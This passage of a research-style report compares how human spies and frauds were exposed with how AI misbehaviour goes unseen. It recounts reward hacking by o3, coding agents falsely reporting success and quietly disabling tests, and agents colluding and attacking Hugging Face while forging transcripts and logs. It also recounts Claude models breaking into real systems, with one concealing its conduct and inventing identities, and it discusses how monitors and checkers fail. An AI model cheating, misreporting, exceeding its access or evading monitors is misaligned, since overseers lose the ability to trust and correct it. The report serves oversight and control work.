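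The Montes investigation nearly went wrong at the start. The FBI usually informed the State Department's Office of Foreign Missions when an inquiry might affect relations with a foreign government. Stars and Stripes (2022) reports that the head of the FBI's Cuba unit therefore described the secret case to the Bureau's liaison officer there, Robert Hanssen. A warning from him to Moscow could easily have reached Havana. Montes was still at her desk when agents came for her in September 2001. She later said she had noticed people following her the week before but felt unable to abandon those she was helping.

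The FBI exposed Rocha too late to protect any secrets. The undercover agent who posed as his new Cuban contact first approached him in November 2022, a decade after he had stopped advising the US military. Over several meetings, Rocha talked proudly about his work for Cuba. The FBI arrested him in December 2023, and a judge later sentenced him to 15 years in prison. In 2026, the US government moved to revoke his citizenship.

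### What exposes ordinary frauds

These cases are unusual even among known deceptions, since the typical fraud in ACFE's study lasted 12 months and only 5% lasted more than five years. Tips exposed 43% of the frauds, internal audits 15% and management reviews 13%. About 5% came to light by accident, and external auditors found no more than 3%. Employees provided 55% of the tips, and customers and suppliers about a third.

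Some detection methods seem to work faster than others. Frauds exposed by surveillance had lasted a median of 6 months, compared with 24 months for those discovered through the police. ACFE takes this as evidence that actively looking for fraud shortens it, which is plausible. But the police may hear about frauds only after every other check has missed them, in which case the 24 months would reflect how well those frauds were hidden.

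Frauds committed by a company, rather than against it, come to light in other ways. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, started with 2,171 shareholder lawsuits filed in the United States between 1996 and 2004. They kept those against American companies with at least $750 million in assets and removed cases that looked frivolous, which left 216 alleged frauds. They read about 800 news articles per case to work out who first exposed each one. At Enron, for example, they credited the Texas edition of the Wall Street Journal instead of Sherron Watkins, the employee whom the press called the whistleblower.

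| Who exposed the fraud | Share |
|---|---|
| Employees | 17% |
| Short sellers, who profit when a share price falls | 15% |
| Financial analysts | 14% |
| Industry regulators | 13% |
| Media | 13% |
| Auditors | 10% |
| SEC | 7% |
| Clients or competitors | 5% |
| Shareholders | 3% |
| Law firms | 3% |

Business Ethics (2010) reported that companies' internal governance exposed another 64 of the 216 frauds. The percentages in the table add up to 100% without these, so they seem to describe only the other 152. If so, employees exposed about 26 frauds, or 12% of the whole sample.

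Employees probably come forward less often in these cases because the wrongdoer is their own company. They may lose their jobs for reporting it, whereas reporting a thieving colleague helps their employer. Of the whistleblowers named in the press, 82% said their company had fired them, forced them out or significantly changed their duties.

Financial rewards appear to encourage employees to expose fraud. American law gives people who expose fraud against the government 15% to 30% of the sum recovered, and much of the healthcare industry's income comes from the government. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in healthcare and 14% in other industries. Healthcare fraud may also be easier for staff to notice, though the difference remained after Dyck and colleagues adjusted for some features of each industry. In ACFE's data, median losses were only slightly lower at organisations that rewarded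 whistleblowers than at the rest. The size of the reward may explain the contrast, since successful claimants in the lawsuits over fraud against the government received an average of $46.7 million.

### How much stays hidden

The estimate by Dyck and colleagues that only about a third of corporate frauds come to light depends on comparing Arthur Andersen's former clients, about a fifth of large listed American companies, with the rest. If the extra scrutiny after Andersen's collapse uncovered every fraud among its clients, and if those clients had been no more dishonest than other companies, then:

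*detection rate = share of other companies exposed / share of former Andersen clients exposed*

For example, if 1% of other companies and 3% of former Andersen clients were found to have committed fraud, the normal detection rate would be one in three. The actual ratio depended on the definition of fraud. It was 0.29 for securities frauds that auditors had exposed and 0.52 for cases in which the SEC had taken action over a company's accounts. The overall estimate of about a third has a 95% confidence interval of 24% to 45%.

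The two assumptions could bias the estimate in opposite directions. The extra scrutiny surely missed some frauds, so the true detection rate may be lower. But if Andersen's clients had committed fraud 50% more often than other companies, the same figures would imply a detection rate of about one in two. Earlier studies had found little difference between Andersen's clients and other companies, which makes such a gap less likely.

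ACFE's figure for the total cost of fraud, more than $5.5 trillion a year, is much rougher. Its examiners estimate that organisations lose 5% of their revenue to fraud, and ACFE applies that percentage to the world's economic output. The 5% is only a professional opinion. Total revenue also differs from economic output because it counts some goods more than once. The steel in a car, for example, counts towards both the steelmaker's revenue and the carmaker's.

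### Did performance reviews catch anyone?

Routine performance reviews exposed none of the nine people, although they sometimes correctly identified poor work by Ames and Hanssen. Reviews may have stopped other deceptions before they grew large enough to make the news.

In ACFE's study, only 12% of fraudsters had received a poor performance evaluation before or during the fraud. The study gives no comparable figure for honest employees, but a company that investigated only employees with poor evaluations would have missed most of these fraudsters. Management review, in which managers examine accounts, transactions and procedures rather than job performance, exposed 13% of the frauds.

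### Which warnings would have stood out at the time?

Somebody had reported a suspicion about each of the four spies years before the arrest:

| Spy | Source of the report | Time from report to arrest |
|---|---|---|
| Ames | A colleague, November 1989 | 4 years |
| Hanssen | His brother-in-law, August 1990 | 10½ years |
| Montes | A coworker, April 1996 | 5½ years |
| Rocha | A Cuban army defector, 2006 | 17 years |

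Nobody has published how many similar reports the agencies received about loyal people, so it is hard to judge whether they ignored obvious warnings. Montes's coworker suspected her partly because she was known to disagree with American policy and had arranged a meeting, but both could also be true of a loyal analyst. Carmichael's feeling that she was hiding something may have grown stronger in his memory after her arrest.

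Other warnings were clear at the time. The colleague who reported Ames connected his sudden wealth with his knowledge of the lost cases, a combination that very few other people could have shared. In 1993 Hanssen approached a Russian military intelligence officer in a garage and said that he was an FBI agent who had spied for the KGB. The officer turned him away, and Russia complained to the US government. The FBI investigated but failed to identify Hanssen, who followed the investigation on the bureau's computers.

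Société Générale also had warning signs that would have been unusual on any trading desk. In July 2007 a senior manager learned that Kerviel's main trading book had twice borrowed €500 million in cash. In November the derivatives exchange Eurex questioned the bank about his trading, but the only one of his superiors who knew of the questions paid them too little attention.

About 14% of the fraudsters in ACFE's study had already been punished or dismissed for fraud. In roughly two-thirds of these cases, or about one in eleven fraudsters overall, the employer they went on to defraud had disciplined them itself.

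A weak warning may still deserve a quick check. Suppose the FBI had received 100 tips as vague as the one about the cash in Hanssen's drawer, and only one concerned a spy. An investigator who spent two days on each, mostly looking at bank records, would finish all 100 in 200 working days, a little less than a year. The FBI spent far longer than that on the innocent CIA officer.

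## Have AI systems done good work while misbehaving unseen?

AI systems have often earned high scores by cheating, and a developer who looked only at the scores would not have known. There is much less evidence of an AI system doing sound work while secretly pursuing a separate aim, as Montes did. Most of that evidence comes from models that researchers altered for an experiment.

An AI system is misaligned when its goals or conduct differ from what its developers and users intend. One cause is how developers train language models such as ChatGPT and Claude. After learning from a huge amount of text, a model attempts many tasks, a grader scores each attempt, and training makes whatever scored well more likely next time. If the grader has a loophole, training rewards the model for using it. The result is reward hacking, in which a model scores well on a task without doing what the score was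 meant to measure. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) describes an early example from a computer game, in which a boat circled to collect bonuses instead of finishing the race.

### A secret aim planted on purpose

In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (March 2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, planted a hidden aim in a model to see whether anyone could find it. They first trained it on invented documents about the biases of reward models, the programs that grade a model's answers during training. One supposed bias was a preference for recipes containing chocolate. They then trained the model to exploit most of these biases and not to admit why. It also exploited the biases left out of this second step, which suggests it had acquired a general aim of pleasing its graders.

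In ordinary conversation the model seemed much like any other assistant, though it might add chocolate to a recipe that didn't need it. A user could have noticed this without guessing why.

Four teams then examined the model without knowing what was wrong with it. Three could study its internal workings and search its training data, and all three found the aim. The fourth could only exchange messages with the model and did not find it. Four teams are too few to show how reliable such audits are. The training documents also described the biases openly, whereas an aim that arose by accident would probably leave no such description.

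A second Anthropic study came closer to ordinary training. For *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues gave a model documents about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on real tasks where those methods worked. According to Rogero, once the model learned to cheat, other misconduct increased drastically, including deception and disrupting monitors. When the researchers asked it to work on a program for detecting cheating, it tried to sabotage the program 12% of the time.

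The researchers then trained the model further on human feedback. This removed the misconduct from casual chats but not from more complex tasks, so anyone who tested the model only by chatting with it would have thought the problem was solved. The misconduct spread much less if the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable, though it's unclear why.

Unaltered models may behave better. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, asked four versions of Claude to do safety research and gave them realistic chances to undermine it. None did so unprompted, according to Clauday's *UK AISI Tested Whether Claude Models Sabotage Safety Research*. This is somewhat reassuring, but only about the kinds of sabotage the testers thought to look for.

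### Invented results in code and research

The evidence of invented results is much stronger, because ordinary models have produced them in ordinary tests. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, asked OpenAI's model o3 to write a fast program. The model wrote one that copied the correct answer from the grader and interfered with the timing, so that it seemed to finish almost instantly (*Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking*, 2025).

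METR found cheating in 0.7% of runs on a broad set of software tasks and in at least 30% of runs on a set of research tasks. On one of the research tasks, o3 eventually cheated in every run. METR thought the rate might be higher on the research tasks because the model could see the whole scoring program, or because the tasks were harder.

METR also tried adding different instructions to one research task and ran each version 20 times:

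| Added instruction | Runs in which o3 planned to cheat |
|---|---|
| None | 80% |
| Use only methods the designer probably intended | 95% |
| Do not cheat | 80% |
| Do not reward hack | 70% |
| Take no shortcuts, because the work will help Alzheimer's research | 70% |

The difference between 80% and 70% is only two runs, so it could easily be chance. Misunderstanding can't explain all of the cheating. METR asked o3 ten times whether its plan for the fast program matched what the user wanted, and it answered no every time, though on some other tasks it reliably answered yes. Human testers could earn money for high scores, but METR knew of only one who had cheated in a similar way, though people have simpler ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late.

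Anyone who read o3's work could usually spot the cheating, because the model described what it was doing. But reading everything takes too long, so METR checked runs with unusually high scores and had another AI model flag suspicious ones. When METR compared the two methods on an older model, high scores led to 3 cases of cheating and the AI monitor to 4, with 2 cases in common. A standard formula for estimating the total, including cases that both methods missed, gives:

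*3 × 4 / 2 = 6*

The two methods found five cases between them, so the estimate implies one more that neither caught. The formula assumes that the methods miss cases independently, but a subtle cheat would probably escape both, so the real number could be higher. An estimate from five cases is also very rough.

Newer models still cheat. Rogero reports that in early 2026 METR found that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts at an early version of one set of programming tasks. In June 2026, Cursor, which makes a coding tool, had an AI auditor review 731 runs of Claude Opus 4.8. The auditor judged that in 63% of the successful runs, the model had looked up a known solution instead of working one out. Scores earned this way are weak evidence of how well the model can solve new problems, though a programmer might reasonably do the same at work. Studies conflict on whether more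 capable models cheat more often.

False reports of success also reach real users. Transluce's *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* covers 8,600 sessions with coding agents, which are AI systems that write and run code with little supervision. In around 2% of sessions the agent severely misrepresented its success, in some cases by falsely claiming that a reviewing agent had approved its work. If sessions are independent, a programmer who runs 50 of them has about a 64% chance of getting at least one such report.

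### Working code with a hidden risk

An agent can also finish a job properly while making later failures more likely. In around 2% of sessions, Transluce found severe monitor evasion, meaning that an agent weakened the checks on its own work. Some agents added code to the main version of a project without permission. Others reasoned that they shouldn't disable a test, then quietly disabled it. The new code may work, but the project has lost a safeguard, and its owner may not find out until something breaks.

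A hidden risk doesn't require misconduct. Zech and colleagues trained a model to detect pneumonia in chest scans. Rogero describes how it learned to recognise scans from hospitals where pneumonia was more common. This raised its score on scans from those hospitals, but it did much worse on unfamiliar ones. The good score was real but, like a fund's record before its first crash, was a poor guide to performance under different conditions.

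### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reconstructed the attack from about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work and more than 70,000 messages and files. Two of the three investigators worked for METR and the third for Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations.

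Each agent in the test had to break into a piece of software, but some of the tasks were impossible by mistake. OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the right answer to any task. They assumed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and reject answers obtained by cheating. About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI had never turned on such a check, so the stolen answers would have passed without the attack.

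Agents also tried to falsify their own transcripts, and at least 96 transcripts, or about 7%, contained false entries. The false entries that investigators noticed were small, obvious tests, but better forgeries would have been harder to notice. In a summary of the investigation, Greenblatt (2026) wrote that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. In one of the worst examples, an agent submitted malicious code with a misleading description. A transcript altered to fool a scorer could still mislead a person who relied on it.

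Most of these agents had impossible tasks and were trying to fake a success. In the period the investigators studied, the agents never found a general way to trick the scorer they imagined, so good results did not hide the attack.

The months before the attack are closer to a case of unseen misconduct. According to Rogero, OpenAI's models had been exploiting one of the company's internal systems for more than two months, first using it to exchange messages and later gaining administrator control. OpenAI noticed only when the system crashed in early July. It closed the gaps and continued training, and within days the models had found a new way to communicate. If cheating raised their scores, the training would have reinforced it. The investigation did not cover this period, so it is unclear how good the models' other work was.

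The investigation had other limits. OpenAI chose the dates the investigation covered and could remove non-public information from the report, though Wijk and colleagues wrote that it had removed nothing important to their conclusions except what they noted in the text. They could not run the main model involved, and they had to rely on often unreliable AI systems to read most of the transcripts.

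### Claude on the real internet

Anthropic reported in September 2026 that four Claude models had entered outside systems during security tests. In each test, the model had to find a secret on a simulated network and was told it had no internet access, but a set-up mistake had connected it to the real internet.

| Model | What it did | How its reasoning described the target |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed, then entered a company's database | Simulated |
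| Opus 4.7 | Downloaded user data in bulk from a real company and deleted records | Real, but part of the exercise |
| Internal research model | Broke into unrelated organisations' systems | Simulated, until it recognised a real company |
| Early version of Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after failing to abort its task | Not yet studied in depth |

Anthropic had announced the first three incidents in July, after reviewing 141,006 test runs. The Opus 4.6 incident happened in January, but the company missed it in that review and found it only in August. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

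In July Anthropic considered these incidents closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that the internet was simulated. It changed that view after experiments on Mythos 5. Anthropic showed fresh copies of the model the evidence from the incident one piece at a time, and the copies judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly treated the evidence as real in only about 1% of its actions.

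Anthropic also replayed part of the incident with stronger signs that the internet was real. Just before the model committed to publishing the software, it wrote that the target might be real in 88% of these replays, up from about 11% without the stronger signs. It still acted outside the test network about 45% of the time, as often as before. When told unambiguously that the system was on the public internet, the model never uploaded the software by its original route, though in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated place to upload it.

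Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in the four cases. But Mythos 5 did try to conceal its conduct in a separate test, which UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes. UK AISI had deliberately given the models internet access. It found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs with seven models. Nine of those 10 runs were among Mythos 5's 43, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (October 2026). The other was one of 35 runs by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

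In the worst run, Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a public software project and made up several online identities to persuade its maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. When someone challenged the code in public, the model edited its earlier activity to look harmless. UK AISI found no resulting harm, but the misconduct went on for up to three days before security staff noticed unusual data leaving the system.

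### Recklessness, error or poor containment?

Ross McKerchar of the security company Sophos considered the Hugging Face attack "more of a containment story than an attacker story". In *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, he drew the same lesson from Anthropic's July incidents. Anthropic agrees that its four incidents would not have happened if the tests had been properly isolated. Badly designed tasks also contributed. When Anthropic replayed the internal research model's run and let the model quit a broken task without penalty, the model quit every time within four steps of losing its original target.

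Containment failures explain how the models reached real systems, but not why they attacked them. Impossible tasks don't fully explain the attacks either, because some of the misconduct in UK AISI's test occurred in runs where the model had the instructions it needed to solve the task properly. The Decoder reported that METR had documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI developers.

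The internal research model stopped when it recognised a real company, but this is weaker evidence of an honest mistake than it first seems. When Anthropic replayed the run from that point, the model stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. If every ten actions gave it another independent 5.5% chance of stopping, it would have about a 43% chance of stopping within 100 actions, but it might never stop if the same reasoning kept leading it to continue.

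Recklessness probably best explains the incidents Anthropic studied. The models kept pursuing their assigned tasks, and Anthropic found no sign of any other goal. This fits the position in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) that its models are very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has discovered. But the company's pre-release tests had not indicated that Mythos 5 would behave this badly. In a later simulation of its incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models.

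Recklessness can also be hard for a monitor to detect. Anthropic tested monitors that read a model's reasoning after the event and found that they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning convinced them that the internet was simulated. Anthropic's new monitors, designed to block dangerous actions as they happen, reliably caught this behaviour.

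## Which lessons carry over to judging AI by its output?

Some security specialists want organisations to guard against AI systems much as they guard against disloyal staff. If the comparison is sound, developers and employers can learn a good deal from cases like Leeson's and Montes's. But the comparison has critics, and some of the checks that work on people have no equivalent for a machine.

### The case for treating AI as an insider

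*Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026), a memo from Apollo Research and the AI Policy Network, applies the American government's definition of insider risk to AI. Under that definition, the risk comes from someone with authorised access to something valuable whose actions can damage national security, intentionally or not. AI models increasingly have such access, since the US military runs them on classified networks. In tests, models have also carried out sabotage and blackmail, lied about their actions and tried to disable oversight. Pistillo and colleagues call the risk from AI "functionally indistinguishable" from the one that people pose.

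This conclusion is fairly easy to reach because the definition covers carelessness as well as treachery. A model that leaks a secret by mistake counts, just as a careless clerk would, but an agency would take different precautions against a careless clerk than against a spy. Pistillo and colleagues also accept that misconduct in adversarial tests doesn't necessarily mean a model will behave the same way at work. They recommend testing models in the conditions where staff will use them, monitoring them continuously, and adding controls to limit the damage if testing and monitoring fail.

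In *I'm Sorry Dave*, Martin and Mercer (2025) start from personnel security, the field of deciding which staff to trust. They define an insider as someone who betrays trust by behaving in potentially harmful ways, and think the definition works equally well for a machine. They also worry that users may trust a nearly always accurate model so much that they miss a very damaging falsehood.

The writer McCallum compares AI agents with rogue traders. Both act for a company with some independence, and the worst damage comes from errors that build up unnoticed. For example, an agent might record sales orders that don't exist, and nobody would find out until an investor or someone reviewing the budget checked whether the orders were real.

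In November 2026, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, told a bank's audience in Sydney that companies should treat some models "as insider risk", according to *Treat your AI models as insider risk* (Neely, 2026). He wanted every model to have its own identity, permissions and audit trail, as an employee does. ICAEW, an accountancy body, recommends segregation of duties and performance reviews for AI agents, but warns against simply copying how managers treat people.

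### Spies or accidents?

Unlike a spy, an AI system may have no motive or plan. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) compares research on AI scheming, the secret pursuit of a misaligned goal, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes sign language. The apes' trainers collected impressive anecdotes, such as the chimpanzee Washoe signing "water bird" when she saw a swan. The psychologist Herb Terrace then recorded every session with his own chimpanzee, Nim, and found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting the signs.

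Summerfield and colleagues, who work at UK AISI, think AI researchers have also relied too much on anecdotes and on tests without proper controls. In one test they describe, researchers told a model to achieve its goal at all costs, then called it scheming when it disabled an oversight mechanism. Summerfield and colleagues say they want better experiments because they take the danger seriously. Even Martin and Mercer doubt that language models intend to deceive anyone.

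Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, argue that the failures of more capable models will look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. They mostly gave models each task at least 30 times and split the errors into two parts:

*error = bias² + variance*

A model's error can be split into bias, which recurs on every attempt, and variance, which changes between attempts. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the larger the share of their error that came from variance.

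An overseer who has a model repeat each task and uses the majority answer can reduce the model's random errors but not its consistent ones. Suppose two models each get 30% of their work wrong. One always fails on the same 30 tasks out of 100, while the other has a 30% chance of failing on any task. If each model does every task nine times and the overseer uses the majority answer, the first still gets 30% wrong, but the second gets only about 10% wrong.

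Some known misconduct is too consistent to be an accident of this kind. OpenAI's o3 cheated in every run of one research task, and Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of simulations of its incident. Hägele and colleagues, who used models from 2025, think their results make research on reward hacking more important. Employers don't have to determine the motive before they act, but they need checks that work against both consistent and random faults.

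### Does a second copy count as a separate checker?

Companies often have an AI model check AI work, and the checker may be the same model that did the work. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, had ten models rate the safety or correctness of code and other actions. The models tended to be more lenient if they had just produced the action in the same conversation than if they saw it in a new one. In one setting, they were five times as likely to approve code that followed a malicious instruction hidden in the files if they had just written it themselves.

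The accuracy index used for polygraphs, on which guessing scores 0.50, can also measure how well a model judges code. A model's ratings of whether code was correct scored 0.99 when it rated the code in a new conversation, but 0.89 when it did so in the same response that produced the code. Simply telling a model that it had written the code made little difference.

A copy in a new conversation is therefore a better checker than the original, but it still has the same blind spots. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had AI judges choose the better of two answers and measured how often they made the same mistakes. If ρ is the average correlation between the errors of *n* judges, then:

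*equivalent number of independent judges = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)*

The main panel had ten judges, made by giving each of five small models two styles of instruction. The correlation between judges was 0.21, which made the panel equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. A panel of GPT, Claude and Grok models was far more accurate, but its correlation was 0.56, so the three were equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. They made the same mistake together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. In another test, adding a second version of a model that differed only in the random start of its training was equivalent to adding 0.11 of an independent judge. An exact copy would presumably add even less.

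Martin and Mercer recommend having models from different vendors check one another. This may help less than they hoped, because Hossain and colleagues found that leading models from different companies shared errors about as much as three Google models did. But the evidence is mixed, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports more shared errors among models from the same developer. Pairing a leading model with a much weaker one reduced the correlation between their errors to 0.07, but the weaker model makes more mistakes.

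These studies measured honest errors, and a shared wrong aim would be worse. If 1 in 100 models would be willing to join a fraud, the chance that two copies of the same model would both be willing is about 1 in 100, compared with 1 in 10,000 for two unrelated models.

Wijk and colleagues, who investigated the Hugging Face attack, used GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, although about 5% of the agents involved were copies of that model. They didn't notice it lying but could not rule out that it had, and its summaries often adopted the viewpoint of the agent under investigation.

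### Records the agent cannot write

Dixon's auditors accepted invoices that Crundwell had forged, and a company that relies on an agent's own report of its work makes a similar mistake. How easily it can find better evidence depends on the task:

| Task | Outside evidence |
|---|---|
| Paying suppliers | The bank's statement and the suppliers' confirmation |
| Taking orders | Payments from customers |
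| Writing code | Tests that the agent can't see or change |
| Proving a theorem | A separate program that checks every step |
| Summarising documents | The documents, if somebody rereads them |
| Advising on strategy | Very little for months or years |

The agent also has to be unable to tamper with the record of its own actions. During the Hugging Face attack, some agents found they could edit the logs in their workspaces, but correctly concluded that OpenAI kept the real record elsewhere. Others found a way to make the real record show a different command from the one they had run. The setup left visible traces, but someone who relied on a single log could have missed them.

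Asking whether a result was feasible, as Société Générale's inspectors did with Kerviel's profits, also works for AI. Suppose an agent reports that it ran 1,000 ten-second simulations one after another and finished in a quarter of an hour. They would have taken 2 hours and 47 minutes, so the agent can't have done what it reported. Such checks are safer when based on computing time than on what human experts can do, because AI improves so quickly that an unprecedented result may well be genuine.

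Developers can also set tasks that have no honest solution, so that any success must come from cheating. Anthropic added such a task to its pre-release tests after its incidents. But impossible tasks can provoke misconduct. The designers of the cybersecurity test that OpenAI used estimate that agents cannot attack 30% to 40% of its targets in the intended way, and the agents that looked for ways to cheat were usually those with impossible tasks. Developers who set such tasks on purpose therefore need to contain the agents properly.

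### Clean records and wider access

If an agent completes 10,000 tasks without a disaster, the rule of three puts the chance of a disaster at no more than about 0.03% per task. A company that runs a million tasks a day could still have 300 disasters a day.

Even this bound applies only if future tasks are like past ones:

*chance of harm per task = share of tasks that are dangerous × chance of harm in a dangerous task*

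Suppose that 1 task in 100,000 gives a model an opportunity to do serious harm, and that the model takes 80% of those opportunities. It would have a 92% chance of completing 10,000 tasks without doing serious harm. If its owner then moved it to a job where 1 task in 10 gave it such an opportunity, it would do serious harm in 8% of tasks. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found only four serious incidents, probably because its models rarely had opportunities to do serious harm and not because they behaved well when they had them.

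If a model behaves differently when it believes nobody is watching, its good behavior on observed tasks puts no limit on what it might do unobserved. Anthropic found a small sign of this when researchers paused replays of the Mythos 5 incident and asked the model whether it might be causing real harm. The model acknowledged the possibility 13% of the time, and 27% of the time when told that its answer was a private note. Its answers therefore depended on who it was told would read them, though these figures don't show whether its actions did.

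Montes's good work helped her gain access to more secrets. Neely points out that a brilliant analyst doesn't get signing rights over a bank's treasury account, because ability and authority are separate questions, but says most companies settle both at once when they install an AI system. Martin and Mercer warn that an agent could also persuade a systems manager to give it more access by claiming it can't do its job otherwise.

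A good record is still useful, since nobody should give wide access to an incompetent agent. But an organisation can be stricter with AI than with people, granting access for a single task and withdrawing it an hour later without offending anyone. It should also treat an updated model as a new recruit, because new training can change how the model behaves.

McCallum suggests an AI version of compulsory leave, in which the company periodically wipes an agent's memory or replaces the agent. This could interrupt a deception that depends on memory, but a new copy of the same model would have the same tendencies. It might also find notes its predecessor left. OpenAI's agents, for example, stored messages for one another in a shared software repository. A different model would be a better replacement, provided somebody also checks the records.

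### What investigators gain and lose

Researchers can replay an AI model's situation with one fact changed to see how it behaves, which nobody could do with Hanssen. Anthropic ran replays of this kind with Mythos 5. In one experiment, researchers inserted a reminder to deal only with the systems named in the task. The model stopped at once in 90% of replays when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40% when it had taken three more turns after the reminder. Such replays are imperfect because another AI model has to imitate the outside systems, and the misconduct may already be under way when the replay begins.

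Investigators can also partly inspect a model's internal workings. Anthropic's tools for translating internal activity into words gave weak evidence that Mythos 5 was sometimes less certain than its statements implied, but one of these tools can produce false explanations. *Barclays built a system to spot AI agents that might go rogue* (Mannix, 2026) describes a research system at the British bank that reads agents' internal states and flags agents that are about to do something risky. Like a polygraph, these tools measure signs that are hard to interpret, but researchers can test them in a way polygraph examiners cannot, by training a copy of a model to deceive and checking whether the tool detects it.

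Other methods do not carry over to AI. Martin and Mercer found no direct equivalent of checking someone's debts, travel or criminal associates. An AI system has no house or salary to check against each other and no obvious reason to fear prison, though the threat of penalties can still influence the company that built it. An AI agent may still leave a money trail. During its incident, Mythos 5 looked for cryptocurrency to buy a phone number that it could use to sign up for email.

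AI agents also work faster than people can check their output. In the Hugging Face attack, agents produced more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. One person spending 30 seconds on each would need over 70 working days to read them. Reviewing the work afterwards is therefore not enough, and some limits have to apply automatically. McCallum gives the example of requiring human approval once an agent places more than ten orders an hour.

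### Ten thousand copies of one model

Screening employees is difficult because a few spies are hidden among thousands of loyal people. Copies of an AI model share the same training, so if one has a serious fault, nearly all of them may have it. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that a model is disloyal, and a company runs 10,000 copies. The average number of disloyal copies is 10, the same as in the polygraph example, but the actual number is either 0 or 10,000.

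This makes the fault easier to detect. One failed polygraph is weak evidence against an employee, even at the sensitive threshold, which 80% of guilty people and 16% of innocent people fail. But a developer with an equally accurate test can give it to ten copies and combine the results, because they all concern the same model. If eight copies fail and two pass, the likelihood ratio is:

*(0.80/0.16)⁸ × (0.20/0.84)² ≈ 22,000*

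This raises the chance that the model is disloyal from 0.1% to about 96%, assuming the ten tests are independent. If the model can recognise all of them as tests, or if they all share a flaw, ten results may provide little more evidence than one.

Mistakes also do more damage with AI, because a developer who approves a disloyal model lets in 10,000 copies of the same insider at once, and the copies may not report one another. Tips exposed more of the frauds in ACFE's study than any other method, but during the Hugging Face attack, over 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board quickly joined in.

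Copies of a model share the same tendencies, but they don't always behave alike, because their instructions differ and chance affects what they do. In UK AISI's test, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of its 43 runs. A developer may therefore need many runs to see a model's tendencies.

### How the lessons hold up

| Lesson from human cases | Verdict for AI | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Separate the doer from the checker | Holds in part | A copy in a new conversation is less lenient but has the same blind spots |
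| Compare reports with outside records | Holds in part | It works for payments and proofs, but some tasks, such as strategic advice, have no prompt outside record |
| Ask whether the stated method could produce the result | Holds | Computing time sets firm limits, though past human performance does not |
| Don't treat a clean record as proof against rare disasters | Holds | The record may contain few dangerous tasks, and the model may act differently when unobserved |
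| Don't let good work alone widen access | Holds | Skill is not evidence of loyalty, and an organisation can easily make an agent's access temporary |
| Make people take leave | Holds in part | Wiping an agent's memory can interrupt a deception, but a new copy has the same tendencies |
| Encourage tips from colleagues | Holds in part | Human staff can still report problems, but copies may join in |
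| Look for unexplained wealth | Fails | An AI system has no salary or lifestyle to compare, though it may leave a money trail |
| Deter misconduct with punishment | Fails | An AI system has no obvious fear of prison, though its developer can face penalties |
| Expect screening to flag far more loyal people than spies | Fails | Developers can combine results from many copies of the same model |
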